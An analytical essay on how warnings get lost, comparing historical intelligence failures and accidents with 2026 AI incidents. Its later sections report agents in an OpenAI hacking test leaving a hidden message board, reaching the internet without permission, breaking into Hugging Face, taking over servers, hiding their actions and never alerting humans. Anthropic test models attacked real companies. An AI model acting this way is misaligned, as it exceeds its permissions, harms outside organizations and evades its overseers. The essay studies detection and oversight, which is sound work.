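| Zacarias Moussaoui, an al Qaeda member training on a jumbo jet simulator | Agents in Minnesota arrested him on August 16, 2001. The CIA's director heard about a week later | FBI headquarters thought his links to a foreign terrorist group too weak to justify a warrant to search his laptop | Perhaps. The Phoenix memo might have made his arrest look more urgent |

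The failure to watchlist Hazmi and Mihdhar is the strongest case for blaming poor information sharing. Mihdhar left the United States in 2000 and returned on July 4, 2001, and border officers could have stopped him if his name had been on the list. By late August, investigators had less than three weeks to find the two men. The FBI's criminal investigators in New York knew al Qaeda well, and one of them asked to join the search. An analyst refused, having misunderstood the rules, which would have allowed it. Finding the two men might have exposed the other hijackers, but al Qaeda might also have gone ahead without the pair.

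The official inquiry, the 9/11 Commission (2004), did not think secrecy explained everything. It observed that the trials for the 1993 World Trade Center bombing had not brought bin Laden's network to policymakers' attention, although prosecutors presented some of the evidence in open court. The report's chapter on reform, *How to Do It?*, says that phrases like "connecting the dots" described the symptoms and not the disease. No one had been in charge of any of these cases and able to draw information from every agency, assign tasks and follow them up. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, had information that would have helped identify Hazmi in January 2000, and others could have obtained it by asking, but no one did.

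### Yom Kippur and October 7

Israel's leaders had much of the evidence they needed before Egypt and Syria attacked on October 6, 1973, but they misread it (Copple, 2024, *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*). Israeli intelligence knew that Egypt had been acquiring aircraft and missiles since late 1972 and had moved troops toward the Suez Canal. But its analysts assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had long-range strike aircraft and enough Scud missiles to deter a counterattack, a belief they called "the Concept". The head of military intelligence therefore watched Egypt's airfields, while Egypt planned to begin by sending ground forces across the canal.

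Egypt encouraged the mistake. It had held exercises near the canal every year since the late 1960s, so the troops' presence looked routine, and shortly before the attack it announced that it had released 20,000 reservists. Israel's plans assumed 48 hours' notice of a war, but it began a partial call-up of its reserves only on the morning of the attack.

An earlier false alarm also did harm. According to a note in Betts (1978), *Analysis, War, and Decision*, the Israeli command had rated an attack more likely in May 1973 than it did in October. The army's chief of staff took the May alarm seriously and lost credibility with the intelligence officers when no war came. He complained that he could no longer argue effectively against them, and so could not persuade his colleagues when he was right.

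A junior intelligence officer in Israel's Southern Command wrote at the start of October that the Egyptian exercise might be cover for an attack, but his superior did not pass his reports on. Even without those reports, the people above him knew about the same troops, but they lacked a reason to doubt the Concept. The foreword to Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor calls this "a poverty of expectations", meaning a fixation on a few dangers that are familiar rather than likely.

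The Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, seems to have been mostly this kind of failure. Copple writes that 14 months earlier, officials in Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence unit, had dismissed a Hamas attack plan as "totally imaginative". In *Interview with Assoc. Prof. Erik J. Dahl* (2024), Dahl, an American scholar of intelligence, says that some of the last warnings came from women who kept watch on the border, and that their male superiors did not listen. In both cases the warning reached someone whose job was to assess it. Sharing it more widely would have helped only if it had reached someone less sure that Hamas would not attempt such an attack.

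### Sharing more or listening better

After 2001, American reformers concentrated on sharing information. The 9/11 Commission objected to need-to-know because it depends on officials knowing in advance who will need a piece of information. Officials could also be prosecuted or disciplined for sharing too much, but faced no penalty for sharing too little. The commissioners wanted agencies to stop treating information as their own and to accept "a duty to the information", which meant making it available.

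The commissioners wanted analysts to write reports that kept the facts separate from the sources and methods behind them, so that as many people as possible could read some version. Other agencies could search for a report and ask for more detail. The network would grant or refuse each request under set rules and record who had seen what. Congress acted on part of this in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which, as the Center for Public Integrity explains, also created a director of national intelligence and a National Counterterrorism Center. OODA Loop's *Can We Hold Them Back a Grade* reports that the commissioners later gave the government a D for its information sharing.

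Betts, a political scientist, had argued a generation earlier that no reorganization could prevent intelligence failures, because evidence is ambiguous, reforms decay, and leaders often hear a correct estimate and reject it. E-International Relations quotes his view that the most crucial mistakes have usually come from the decision makers who read intelligence, and seldom from the people who collect it. More sharing also gives people more to read, and Betts recalled that even as a low-level member of the National Security Council staff, he never had time to read all the analyses relevant to his work. The CIA's *Enemies of Intelligence*, a review of a later book by Betts, lists his objections that centers built to combine intelligence reduce competition between analysts, create new barriers, and harden into large bureaucracies.

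Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, finds a paradox in Betts's work. Accurate signals are always somewhere in the system before a major failure, yet failures are inevitable. That inevitability is a good reason to distrust anyone who promises to prevent all surprises, but a weaker reason not to share information, because a reform that prevented even one failure in five would be worth having.

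Dahl partly disagrees with both sides. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), he compared failures with successes and concluded that success depends less on imagination or better analysis than on precise, tactical intelligence and leaders willing to act on it. His main conventional cases are Pearl Harbor and the Battle of Midway six months later. He argues that analysts presented useful information before both. Kimmel was not receptive to the idea of a carrier attack on Hawaii, but his successor, Chester Nimitz, believed his intelligence officers and had his own carriers waiting near Midway. In the terrorist attacks Dahl examined, a lack of specific intelligence was about as much to blame as unreceptive leaders.

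Dahl and the Commission disagree less than they appear to. In early 2000 the CIA knew that a particular al Qaeda suspect had a visa for the United States. FBI investigators could have used this precise information, but they worked for a different agency and did not get it. Sharing helps most with facts that a particular person elsewhere can use, and much less with general warnings, because leaders usually have too many of those already. According to the Hoover Institution, American intelligence had 33 communications in the summer of 2001 alone that indicated a possible imminent terrorist attack.

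### What happened when agencies shared more

On December 25, 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a Nigerian, tried to blow up an airliner as it approached Detroit. His father had told the US embassy in Nigeria that November that he feared his son had become involved with extremists in Yemen. The embassy reported this to Washington, and the National Counterterrorism Center put the son's name in its database. American intelligence agencies also had reports that al Qaeda's branch in Yemen was planning an attack and working with a Nigerian.

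Analysts had access to all of this, but nobody put it together. Abdulmutallab kept his American visa and was never put on the no-fly list. The plane survived because the bomb in his underwear failed to explode properly. A White House review concluded in January 2010 that agencies had shared the information but had failed to connect and understand it. It also found that nobody was clearly responsible for following such leads to the end. The Commission had made a similar complaint about the cases of 2001. One trivial obstacle was a misspelling of his name, which kept a check from finding his visa.

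Wider access also carried risks. After 2001 the State Department made many of its diplomatic cables available on a classified network used throughout the military. Chelsea Manning, a junior Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 of them and gave them to WikiLeaks, which began publishing them in November 2010. The network's security measures did not detect the copying. Investigators learned of it because she confided in a hacker, who reported her. The State Department then took its database off the network, so people who had used it properly also lost access.

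The leak is an imperfect test of the Commission's proposal, because the commissioners had asked for limits on each user's access to particular data and for a record of every query. The government opened the files before it had controls that could detect one analyst downloading a quarter of a million documents. A system with those controls might have kept the cables secret while preserving analysts' access to them. Even so, someone with permission to read a document can usually find a way to copy it, and the risk of a leak rises with the number of readers.

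### Hindsight and the successes nobody studies

People who know how something ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known historical events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them the outcome. Those readers rated that outcome as more likely than the others did, even when he told them to answer as if they did not know it. Members of a commission of inquiry always know the outcome, and Tokyo's request for ship positions looks ominous now because of what happened to those ships.

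Leaders who dismiss warnings are usually right. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office official who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every prediction of war, and said he "was only wrong twice". A commander who had gone on full alert at every sign of trouble in 1941 would have worn out his crews and planes, and his subordinates might have stopped believing him before December.

Another problem is that researchers have studied strategic surprise mainly by analyzing failures, as *Early Warning Revisited* notes. According to War Room, the US Army War College's journal, thwarted attacks far outnumber successful ones but attract less attention. Some correct warnings even look like mistakes, because an enemy that has lost the advantage of surprise may cancel the attack an analyst predicted.

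It is hard to say how much secrecy matters, because every famous failure involved restrictions on information, and so did the successes. Nimitz could prepare for Midway because American codebreakers had read Japanese naval messages, and secrecy let them keep reading. A fair estimate would compare how often warnings got through under tight and loose restrictions, including the many times when no attack followed, but nobody has that record. Secrecy can also delay research on these failures. The New York Sun's *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94, Defense Analyst* recounts that Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor appeared five years after she finished it because the National Security Agency had barred its publication, although she had used only public documents.

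### How AI misbehavior differs

An AI company looking for early signs of misbehavior has some advantages over Kimmel, because it may not have an enemy. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, point out that military surprises have historically involved someone who intended them, whereas technological ones can occur "without human intention". If an agent breaks out of a test because of badly designed software, no enemy is staging exercises to make the breakout look normal, and there is usually no enemy who will change his codes on learning what the company has seen. The main reason for MAGIC's short distribution list therefore has no close equivalent in such a case, though companies still have unpatched flaws and customers' data to protect.

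The advantage is smaller if the model itself hides what it is doing. Some of the agents in METR's 44 cases tried to hide what they had done. Developers could also come to expect good behavior from a model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test, as Israeli analysts came to expect troops at the canal because of Egypt's exercises.

Much of the evidence of AI misbehavior is also easier to get than evidence of a planned attack. Intelligence agencies have to intercept an enemy's messages or recruit informants, and what they miss is usually gone. A developer's own computers record much of what its AI agents do, so staff can review it later. They can also test whether a different monitor would have caught a problem sooner. OpenAI estimated how early its newer monitor would have caught the Hugging Face breach, although a full check would also count how often the monitor goes off in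 ordinary weeks. No such test is possible for the autumn of 1941, so we can't know how many false alarms Kimmel would have raised if he had been more vigilant.

But the developer may be the only one with those records. In 1941 the Army and the Navy both worked on Japan's codes, and in 2001 the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency each collected intelligence on al Qaeda, so one agency could sometimes find what another had missed or withheld. A government office or a rival company has no comparable way to see a developer's tests. If the developer doesn't keep the logs, doesn't read them or doesn't tell anyone what they contain, outsiders may learn of the behavior only when it reaches their own systems.

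## Accidents whose warning signs were known elsewhere

Accidents resemble AI misbehavior more closely than surprise attacks do, because a faulty machine will fail again wherever the same conditions arise, until someone links the cases and fixes the fault. If the first failure does little harm, the people who see it can warn everyone who uses the same machine. In each of the five cases below, someone saw the danger before most of the victims were harmed. In three of them the knowledge stayed inside a company or regulator that had no orders to keep it secret, and in the other two a government treated it as a state secret.

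### Warnings that stayed inside a company

On December 1, 1974, TWA flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, outside Washington, in cloud and strong winds. The controller cleared it for the approach while it was 44 miles out. The crew took this to mean they could descend to 1,800 feet, an altitude that was safe only much closer to the runway. The plane hit Mount Weather, about 25 miles from the airport, killing all 92 people aboard.

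About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. The crew told United, which had recently started a program for such reports, and United warned its own pilots. No rule stopped it from warning TWA's pilots too, but airlines had no regular way to tell each other about near misses.

A transcript in the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975) shows that the TWA captain noticed a higher minimum altitude on his chart, 3,400 feet, for the stretch before a point called Round Hill. The crew discussed this and decided that the controller's clearance allowed them to go lower. A pilot who had heard about United's escape would probably have trusted the chart.

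The underlying confusion was already known outside United, however. The US Air Force had questioned the rules on approach clearances in 1967, and TWA itself wrote to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on July 1, 1970, calling the situation potentially disastrous. The FAA promised a study and, that December, cautioned its controllers in an internal notice, which it cancelled the following June. The NTSB, which investigates American air accidents, blamed the crew's decision to descend, but traced that decision to unclear procedures that left pilots and controllers with different ideas of who was responsible for keeping the plane clear of the ground. It listed the FAA's slowness as a contributing factor. The regulator had known about the general problem for seven years and done too little, while the one recent, specific example stayed within United.

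The Three Mile Island accident followed a similar course over a longer period. On September 24, 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and let cooling water escape from the reactor. But a gauge showed the water level rising in the pressurizer, a tank that helps control pressure in the cooling system, so the operators concluded that they had too much water and cut back the emergency pumps. The mistake did no damage because the reactor was running at only 9% power and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes.

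On March 28, 1979, operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania faced the same combination of a stuck valve and a misleading gauge, this time at 97% power. Their reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox, and they too cut back the emergency cooling. The valve stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes, and about half of the core melted.

The Kemeny Commission, which President Carter appointed to investigate, found that engineers at Babcock & Wilcox had understood the danger. In February 1978, 13 months before the accident, one of them, Bert Dunn, wrote that the Davis-Besse event could well have damaged the fuel if the reactor had been at full power. He urged the company to give operators clear instructions about when they could safely cut back the emergency pumps. Colleagues who dealt with customers worried that following the new instruction might fill the pressurizer completely, and asked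 another department to settle the question. Nobody had settled it by the day of the accident, so the instruction never went out, even though no confidentiality rule was involved.

The commission put much of the blame on other problems. Poor training had taught operators to fear a full pressurizer more than a loss of coolant. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, which the operators took to mean that it had closed. In the commission's view, all these deficiencies made such an accident inevitable. But the poor training is hard to separate from the lost warning, since Dunn was asking for a change in what operators learned. Edward Frederick, one of the operators on duty, later wrote that nobody in his job should face a situation that an engineer has not already analyzed, but an engineer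 had already analyzed the one he faced.

In the third case, only the manufacturer was in a position to see the pattern. The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Eleven were in use in the United States and Canada. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, three of which killed the patient.

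The first overdose happened in Marietta, Georgia, on June 3, 1985. The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could have caused it, and the company said no. A second patient received an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, that July. AECL blamed a faulty switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the failure, and told users that the machine was now much safer. The Georgia patient sued in October. When a hospital in Yakima, Washington, reported a suspicious injury, AECL replied in February 1986 that the machine could not have caused it and that no similar injuries had occurred elsewhere.

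A month later, on March 21, a patient in Tyler, Texas, received an overdose that eventually killed him. AECL told the hospital that it knew of no other accidents and suggested that an electrical fault was to blame. The hospital found no such fault and put the machine back into service on April 7. Four days later the machine gave a second patient a fatal overdose. The hospital's physicist and the operator then worked out how to reproduce the failure. If the operator corrected a typing error within about eight seconds, the screen showed the new settings but the machine did not fully adopt them. It could then fire a beam meant for producing X-rays directly at the patient.

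Better information could plausibly have saved the second Tyler patient, because a hospital that knew of three earlier injuries would have had good reason to keep the machine switched off after March 21. It is less clear that this information would have saved the first patient, because nobody yet knew what caused the overdoses. The last death is even harder to blame on missing information. In January 1987, eight months after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had declared the machine defective, a different software error caused a fatal overdose in a second Yakima patient. That case led the hospital to re-examine its first patient, in effect a look-back review, and to conclude that the machine had injured her too.

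Leveson and Turner trace the accidents chiefly to design. AECL had reused software from an earlier machine, the Therac-20, and removed the hardware safeguards that had protected patients from software errors. In 1986 a physicist in Chicago found that the software error that typing had triggered at Tyler also affected the Therac-20, but there it only blew fuses, so the warning sign looked like a maintenance nuisance. Therac-25 operators had also grown used to error messages, which at one clinic appeared about 40 times on some days and were mostly harmless.

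### Warnings that a government kept secret

The Chernobyl reactor that exploded on April 26, 1986, was an RBMK, a Soviet type with a flaw in its emergency shutdown system. Control rods slow a reactor by absorbing neutrons, and inserting them all is supposed to shut it down. In an RBMK, a length of graphite hung beneath each rod. When a rod was fully raised, there was water below the graphite, and as the rod came down, the graphite displaced it. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so for the first few seconds a shutdown could speed up the reaction at the bottom of the core. The danger was greatest if the operators had raised nearly all the rods, as they had that night.

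Two earlier events had revealed weaknesses in the design. On November 30, 1975, operators at the Leningrad plant restarted an RBMK with too few rods left in the core. Part of the core overheated, a fuel channel burst, and radioactive material escaped. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in the channel. According to a 1991 Soviet inquiry reprinted in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), the experts who studied the event understood that the reactor's design was at fault, but the people running other RBMKs did not learn the real causes.

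The barrier was partly formal, because the Leningrad plant belonged to the ministry that built nuclear weapons, while Chernobyl belonged to the energy ministry. *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)* (Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, 2024) describes how the weapons ministry kept the investigation to itself and refused to let the energy ministry's staff read the findings. Vitaly Borets, a trainee from Chernobyl who was at Leningrad at the time, went to the control room the day after the accident and asked to see the shift log, but the director had forbidden staff to share it with people from the other ministry. The article relies mostly on memoirs, some by men with reputations to defend, though its main point agrees with the official inquiry.

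Some of what the investigators learned did reach Chernobyl, but without the reasoning behind it. After the Leningrad accident, designers required at least 15 control rods' worth of absorbing power to stay in the core. Chernobyl's operators knew the number but thought it was meant to help them keep power evenly spread. Nobody had told them that going below it could stop the emergency shutdown from working. They went below the limit for several hours on April 25, apparently without much alarm, and did so again before the explosion.

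The second warning came in late 1983, when engineers starting up new reactors at Ignalina, in Lithuania, and at Chernobyl measured the rods' perverse effect directly. This time the chief designer's organization did spread the news. In 1984 it told every RBMK plant that it intended to limit how many rods operators could raise completely, but it never imposed the limit. The IAEA's advisers write that people apparently widely believed the dangerous conditions would never occur, and that the matter was then forgotten. Secrecy cannot explain this part of the failure, because the information had reached the plant, though not in a form that told the operators how serious the danger was.

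The first report by the IAEA's advisers, in 1986, relied on a Soviet account that left out the fault in the rods and blamed the operators almost entirely. Foreign analysts could not make their calculations match the explosion without some further cause, and they publicly suggested the rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987. By 1992 the advisers put more weight on the design and on a regulator too weak to resist pressure for production. They still faulted the operators, above all for changing a test on the spot and running it at 200 megawatts when the plan called for at least 700. Pressure to keep generating electricity also played a part at Leningrad, where the operators had disconnected the wrong turbine and hurried to make up the lost output.

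SARS, a new and sometimes fatal pneumonia, was an outbreak rather than an accident, but doctors faced the same task of linking scattered cases. The first known patient fell ill in Guangdong province, in southern China, in mid-November 2002. According to the political scientist Yanzhong Huang in the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004), a team of national and provincial experts finished a report on the disease on January 27, 2003, and sent it to the provincial health bureau marked "top secret". For three days, no official with permission to open it was available.

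The marking also barred Guangdong's health officials from discussing the disease with other provinces or with neighboring Hong Kong. State secrets rules classified any outbreak of infectious disease until the health ministry or a body it authorized announced it, so a doctor or journalist who spoke first risked prosecution. On February 21 a doctor who had treated patients in Guangdong checked into a Hong Kong hotel and infected other guests, who carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. By August mainland China had recorded more than 5,300 cases and 349 deaths.

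Even without the secrecy, the report might have had only a limited effect. According to Huang, it did not mention that the disease appeared to be highly contagious or call for strict precautions. After officials opened it, the province sent a bulletin to its hospitals, but few health workers noticed because most were away for the Chinese New Year. Around February 7 the ministry told other provinces and the World Health Organization (WHO) about the outbreak. Yet when Beijing's first patient entered a military hospital on March 2, the doctors there still knew little about the disease. Canada, which had no such secrecy, also struggled to control it.

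Officials had reasons for silence that had little to do with national security. They feared for the economy, and a new government was due to take office in March. The Hoover Institution similarly attributes the late reporting to bureaucratic habit and a wish for stability during the change of leaders. A Shanghai doctor quoted in ChinaFile's *How the Chinese Spread SARS* said that social stability was worth keeping a few people's deaths secret. The secrecy law gave officials a convenient way to stay quiet, but if they were determined to, they might have found another way without it.

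Ordinary bureaucratic divisions also restricted access to SARS figures and virus samples. Beijing's military hospitals kept their figures from the health ministry until mid-April. Only the national disease control center could legally hold samples of the virus, so researchers from other institutions who went to Guangdong returned without any. On February 18, after examining two samples, the center's chief virologist wrongly announced that the cause was chlamydia, a bacterium.

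### Rules and habits compared

The table gives Chernobyl two rows because a different barrier stopped each of its two warnings. The interval runs from the precursor to the disaster or, for the Therac-25, to the first fatal overdose. For SARS, it runs from the secret report to the hotel outbreak.

| Precursor | Who knew | Barrier | Interval | What joined the cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United's near miss at Dulles, 1974 | United and its pilots | Habit: airlines did not exchange such reports | About 6 weeks | The inquiry into the TWA crash |
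| Stuck valve at Davis-Besse, 1977 | Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox | Habit: an unanswered question between departments | 18 months | The inquiries into Three Mile Island |
| Therac-25 overdose in Georgia, 1985 | The hospital and AECL | Mostly habit: AECL denied the problem, and hospitals had no duty to report to the FDA | 9 months | A physicist's tests at Tyler, then the FDA |
| Leningrad accident, 1975 | The weapons ministry | Formal rule: the ministry's secrecy | 10 years and 5 months | Soviet and foreign studies after Chernobyl |
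| Rod tests at Ignalina and Chernobyl, 1983 | The designers, and the plants they notified | Habit: nobody followed up | Almost 2½ years | Foreign calculations, then Soviet admissions |
| Guangdong's report on SARS, 2003 | Provincial and national health officials | Formal rule: a "top secret" marking and the state secrets law | 25 days | Doctors abroad, the WHO and a Beijing whistleblower |

Two of the six barriers were formal rules, though famous disasters don't show how common each kind of barrier is. A doctor in Guangdong could have gone to prison for telephoning a colleague in Hong Kong, while United's safety staff were free to call TWA.

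A habit can hide a warning more thoroughly than a law, because people who do not know about a problem will not ask about it. Borets knew there had been an accident at Leningrad and went to ask about it, so a rule was needed to keep him from reading the log. TWA's pilots did not know there was anything to ask about, and neither did the OpenAI leaders who had not heard of the message board.

The Therac-25 case falls between the two. AECL was free to tell hospitals about each other's patients, but it was facing a lawsuit and had a product to sell. Its statements to Yakima and Tyler were false, but the employees who made them may not have known this, because news of the earlier cases might not have reached everyone who answered hospitals' questions. Manufacturers had to report certain injuries to the FDA, but hospitals did not, so the agency depended heavily on the company it was supposed to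 check. An AI developer is in much the same position as AECL if each of its customers sees only one strange event.

The habits behind a formal secrecy rule may also remain after the rule is removed. The Soviet designers told the plants about the control rod problem in 1984, and the Chinese health ministry told the provinces about SARS in February 2003. Little happened in either case. Openness would have given people more time to act, but someone would still have had to explain why the information mattered and check that the recipients had acted on it.

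### Design faults, training and production pressure

Each of the four accidents has a competing explanation that doesn't depend on whether people shared information. The RBMK's control rods were dangerous regardless of who knew about them, and so was the Therac-25 without hardware safeguards. A better design is usually a more reliable remedy than a warning, because it works even when people are tired, busy or badly trained. After Chernobyl, Soviet engineers fitted new rods that left no column of water beneath the graphite, so operators no longer had to understand that hazard to avoid it.

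But learning of a fault leads engineers to fix it, and a warning can protect people in the meantime. The rival explanations therefore weaken the secrecy explanation most where those responsible already knew of the problem and left it alone. The FAA had TWA's letter for more than four years. The Soviet designers had themselves measured the effect of the rods, and they announced their main safety improvements less than seven weeks after the explosion, which suggests they already knew what needed fixing. Even in these cases, more openness might have helped if outsiders had used the information to press for repairs.

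Production pressure can also lead operators to ignore a warning they have read, if they expect punishment for lost output, so telling Chernobyl's night shift about Leningrad might have changed nothing. The Soviet investigators, however, argued that the operators might not have taken such risks if they had known that the emergency shutdown could fail. That seems plausible, since the operators were risking their own lives, but it can't be tested.

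The case for sharing is strongest where the missing message was short and the person who needed it could have acted on it at once. The TWA crew needed to know that 1,800 feet was too low before Round Hill, and the operators at Three Mile Island needed to know that a rising gauge did not prove the reactor had enough water. Habit kept both messages from reaching them. The two cases of state secrecy are less clear, because the secret report on SARS left out the most useful fact and Chernobyl's operators would have needed a lesson in reactor physics as well as the news from Leningrad. Formal secrecy still did harm, because it kept the Leningrad findings from an entire ministry for a decade, during which engineers there could have worked out the lesson for themselves.

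## What the AI incidents of 2026 show

After an air crash or a reactor accident, investigators with legal powers usually establish who knew about the danger and when. For AI incidents, most of this information has come from the AI companies, which choose what to publish. For a few of the 2026 incidents, the companies and outside researchers have published enough to trace what different groups knew and what they did about it.

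### Who knew what at OpenAI

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI ran the test in computing environments it meant to keep sealed, and turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Agents in earlier training runs had begun leaving each other messages. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, except for the day Hugging Face cut the agents off, which comes from Wijk and colleagues.

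| Date | What happened | Who knew, and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in a training run left a note on an internal server, asking other agents for a missing file. Others added notes, which became a message board | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has said |
| Around May 26 | Agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw this and saw the board |
| June 27 | Agents probed the research network | A security tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and the board, and advised that the run could continue |
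| July 5 | Heavy agent traffic had knocked out the server the night before | Responders found signs of an administrator-level takeover. Their leaders did not know about the board |
| July 7 | Cyber tests resumed on a rebuilt server | OpenAI had blocked the routes it knew about |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13. OpenAI noticed nothing |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | OpenAI got in touch as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe |
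| July 19 | Agents took over part of OpenAI's research systems | An alert led staff to stop ExploitGym. They saw no link with Hugging Face |
| July 20 | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | The two companies compared evidence and realized they were probably investigating the same event |

OpenAI's discovery on July 20 came 55 days after the team's first sighting, around May 26, and 23 days after the June 27 alert. The time before the break-in matters more, because staff could still have prevented it then. They had about 46 days after the first sighting, 14 after the alert, and six after the response to the server failure.

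Once the two companies shared their findings, they made the connection within a day. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and its own investigation had identified the name of OpenAI's server and the agents' outside storage account. The companies had been in contact on July 17, when one held the attackers' logs and the other held the victim's. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found the server's name. If Hugging Face already had it on July 17, a more open conversation that day might have joined the two investigations before the agents took over part of OpenAI's systems on July 19.

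OpenAI made its discovery after a second break-in, not by reviewing what staff had seen in May and June. On July 19, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. The alert that followed led staff to the stored files, and those files led them to Hugging Face. Without the second break-in, the delay could have been longer.

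### Which steps failed

Nothing published so far shows that a formal secrecy rule kept any of these reports from someone who needed them. OpenAI's account does not mention anyone who asked about the agents and was refused an answer because of such a rule. Confidentiality may have mattered indirectly, though. Only a small number of employees used the unreleased model behind most of the break-in, and in 2025 OpenAI had limited who could discuss some unreleased work, so few people outside the project may have been in a position to notice anything odd.

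The first failure was that nobody seems to have noticed the board for two weeks. OpenAI found out only later that an agent had written a file to the server as early as April 20. The company was not running its monitors of models' written reasoning on these tests. It estimates that its newer monitors would have given more than a day's warning, but staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier without any such monitor.

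The agents also witnessed the misbehavior, but none is known to have told a human. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents trying to warn people about the cheating or the attack. They found three to six that briefly considered it and none that tried. Some reasoned that it wasn't their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone. One agent that came across a private key called for urgent containment, but it did so on the message board, where only other agents were likely to read it. A developer could give agents a way to report problems, although an agent that has joined in the misbehavior may not report it reliably.

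OpenAI has not said whom, if anyone, the team that saw the board in May told about it. By July 5, however, three groups each held part of the evidence. The May team knew about the messages and the internet access, the June staff knew about the messages and the probing, and the July responders knew about the takeover. On its own, the takeover looked like a compromised machine that the responders could rebuild. As in a hidden-profile task, each group's facts supported a milder conclusion than all the facts did together.

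OpenAI's later response suggests that its leaders would have acted differently on July 5 if they had seen the rest of the evidence. When the company understood what had happened, on July 20, it stopped all ExploitGym runs and cut the research environment's outside connections. But by then there was a victim and the story was about to become public, which gave the company reasons to act that it did not have on July 5.

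The June 27 decision is harder to blame on missing information, since the on-call staff knew about both the board and the probing. The setting may have misled them. ExploitGym rewards hacking, so probing a network can look like a sign that the test is going well, much as Egypt's troop movements in 1973 looked like another exercise. A specialist in how models learn to cheat might have been more alarmed, but OpenAI has not said whether anyone consulted one.

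An earlier alarm would help only if the person who received it stopped the run. OpenAI now expects staff who are paged by a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff who are unsure should therefore pause, but the rule would not have prevented the mistake of June 27 if the staff on duty felt sure that nothing was wrong.

The delay also did harm that a faster response in July could not have undone. The unreleased model was in training while the board and the unauthorized internet access existed. OpenAI later searched the reasoning from one of the training runs and found that the overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents had stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, had risen sharply. Training had sometimes rewarded this behavior. After OpenAI rebuilt the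 server and wiped the old messages, agents built a new board by a different method within about two days. Acting on the May sighting could have removed the opportunity before the model had so much practice.

Better test design might have made much of this unnecessary. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and outside researchers had suggested that some tasks were impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents facing an impossible task had a strong incentive to look for a way to cheat. Removing such tasks would probably have meant that fewer agents looked for one, regardless of who knew about the board.

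### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its past cybersecurity tests for cases in which a model had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of 141,006 test runs had led to unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on the first day of the review, had identified all three incidents by the second, and told the affected organizations on July 27.

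The incidents had a simpler cause than the one at OpenAI. Irregular, a testing company, had built the environments, and a misunderstanding between it and Anthropic left them connected to the internet. Anthropic had told its models that the environments were offline. In the most serious incident, a model attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. Another model published a malicious software package that was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. A third scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the company was real.

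This comes close to a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one condition and leaves the others mostly unchanged. Anthropic had the transcripts before July 21, and presumably the means to search them. That week it gained a reason to look and a rough description of what to look for. Within two days, it found evidence that had gone unrecognized for about three months, or nearly four if the first incident was at the start of April.

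The incidents occurred in only six runs, or one in 23,501, which helps explain why nobody had come across them by chance. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, says that the company had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random 1% sample has about a 6% chance of including any of the six runs, and a 10% sample has a 47% chance. Even then, the reviewer has to recognize the behavior. A full search is the only reliable way to find something so rare, but a company has little reason to run one until it knows what to look for.

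By the time Anthropic published, it had reached two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Hugging Face did notice that it had been attacked, and its announcement helped prompt the events that followed. If developers wait for victims to complain, they will learn mainly about attacks on organizations with good security and attacks too large to miss.

This case shows that one company's disclosure can shorten another's recognition delay without giving much away. Anthropic needed to know that models under test had reached the internet and broken into someone's systems, but it did not need OpenAI's model, logs or the details of an unpatched flaw. The two companies' faults were different, so even a loose description was enough.

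But this is a single case, and there is no similar company that didn't hear the news to compare it with. Anthropic might have found the incidents anyway as its monitoring improved. No secrecy rule had hidden them from the company, since the transcripts were its own. Anthropic says its monitoring had mainly missed tests run by outside partners. OpenAI's disclosure made up for this gap, which better monitoring could also have closed.

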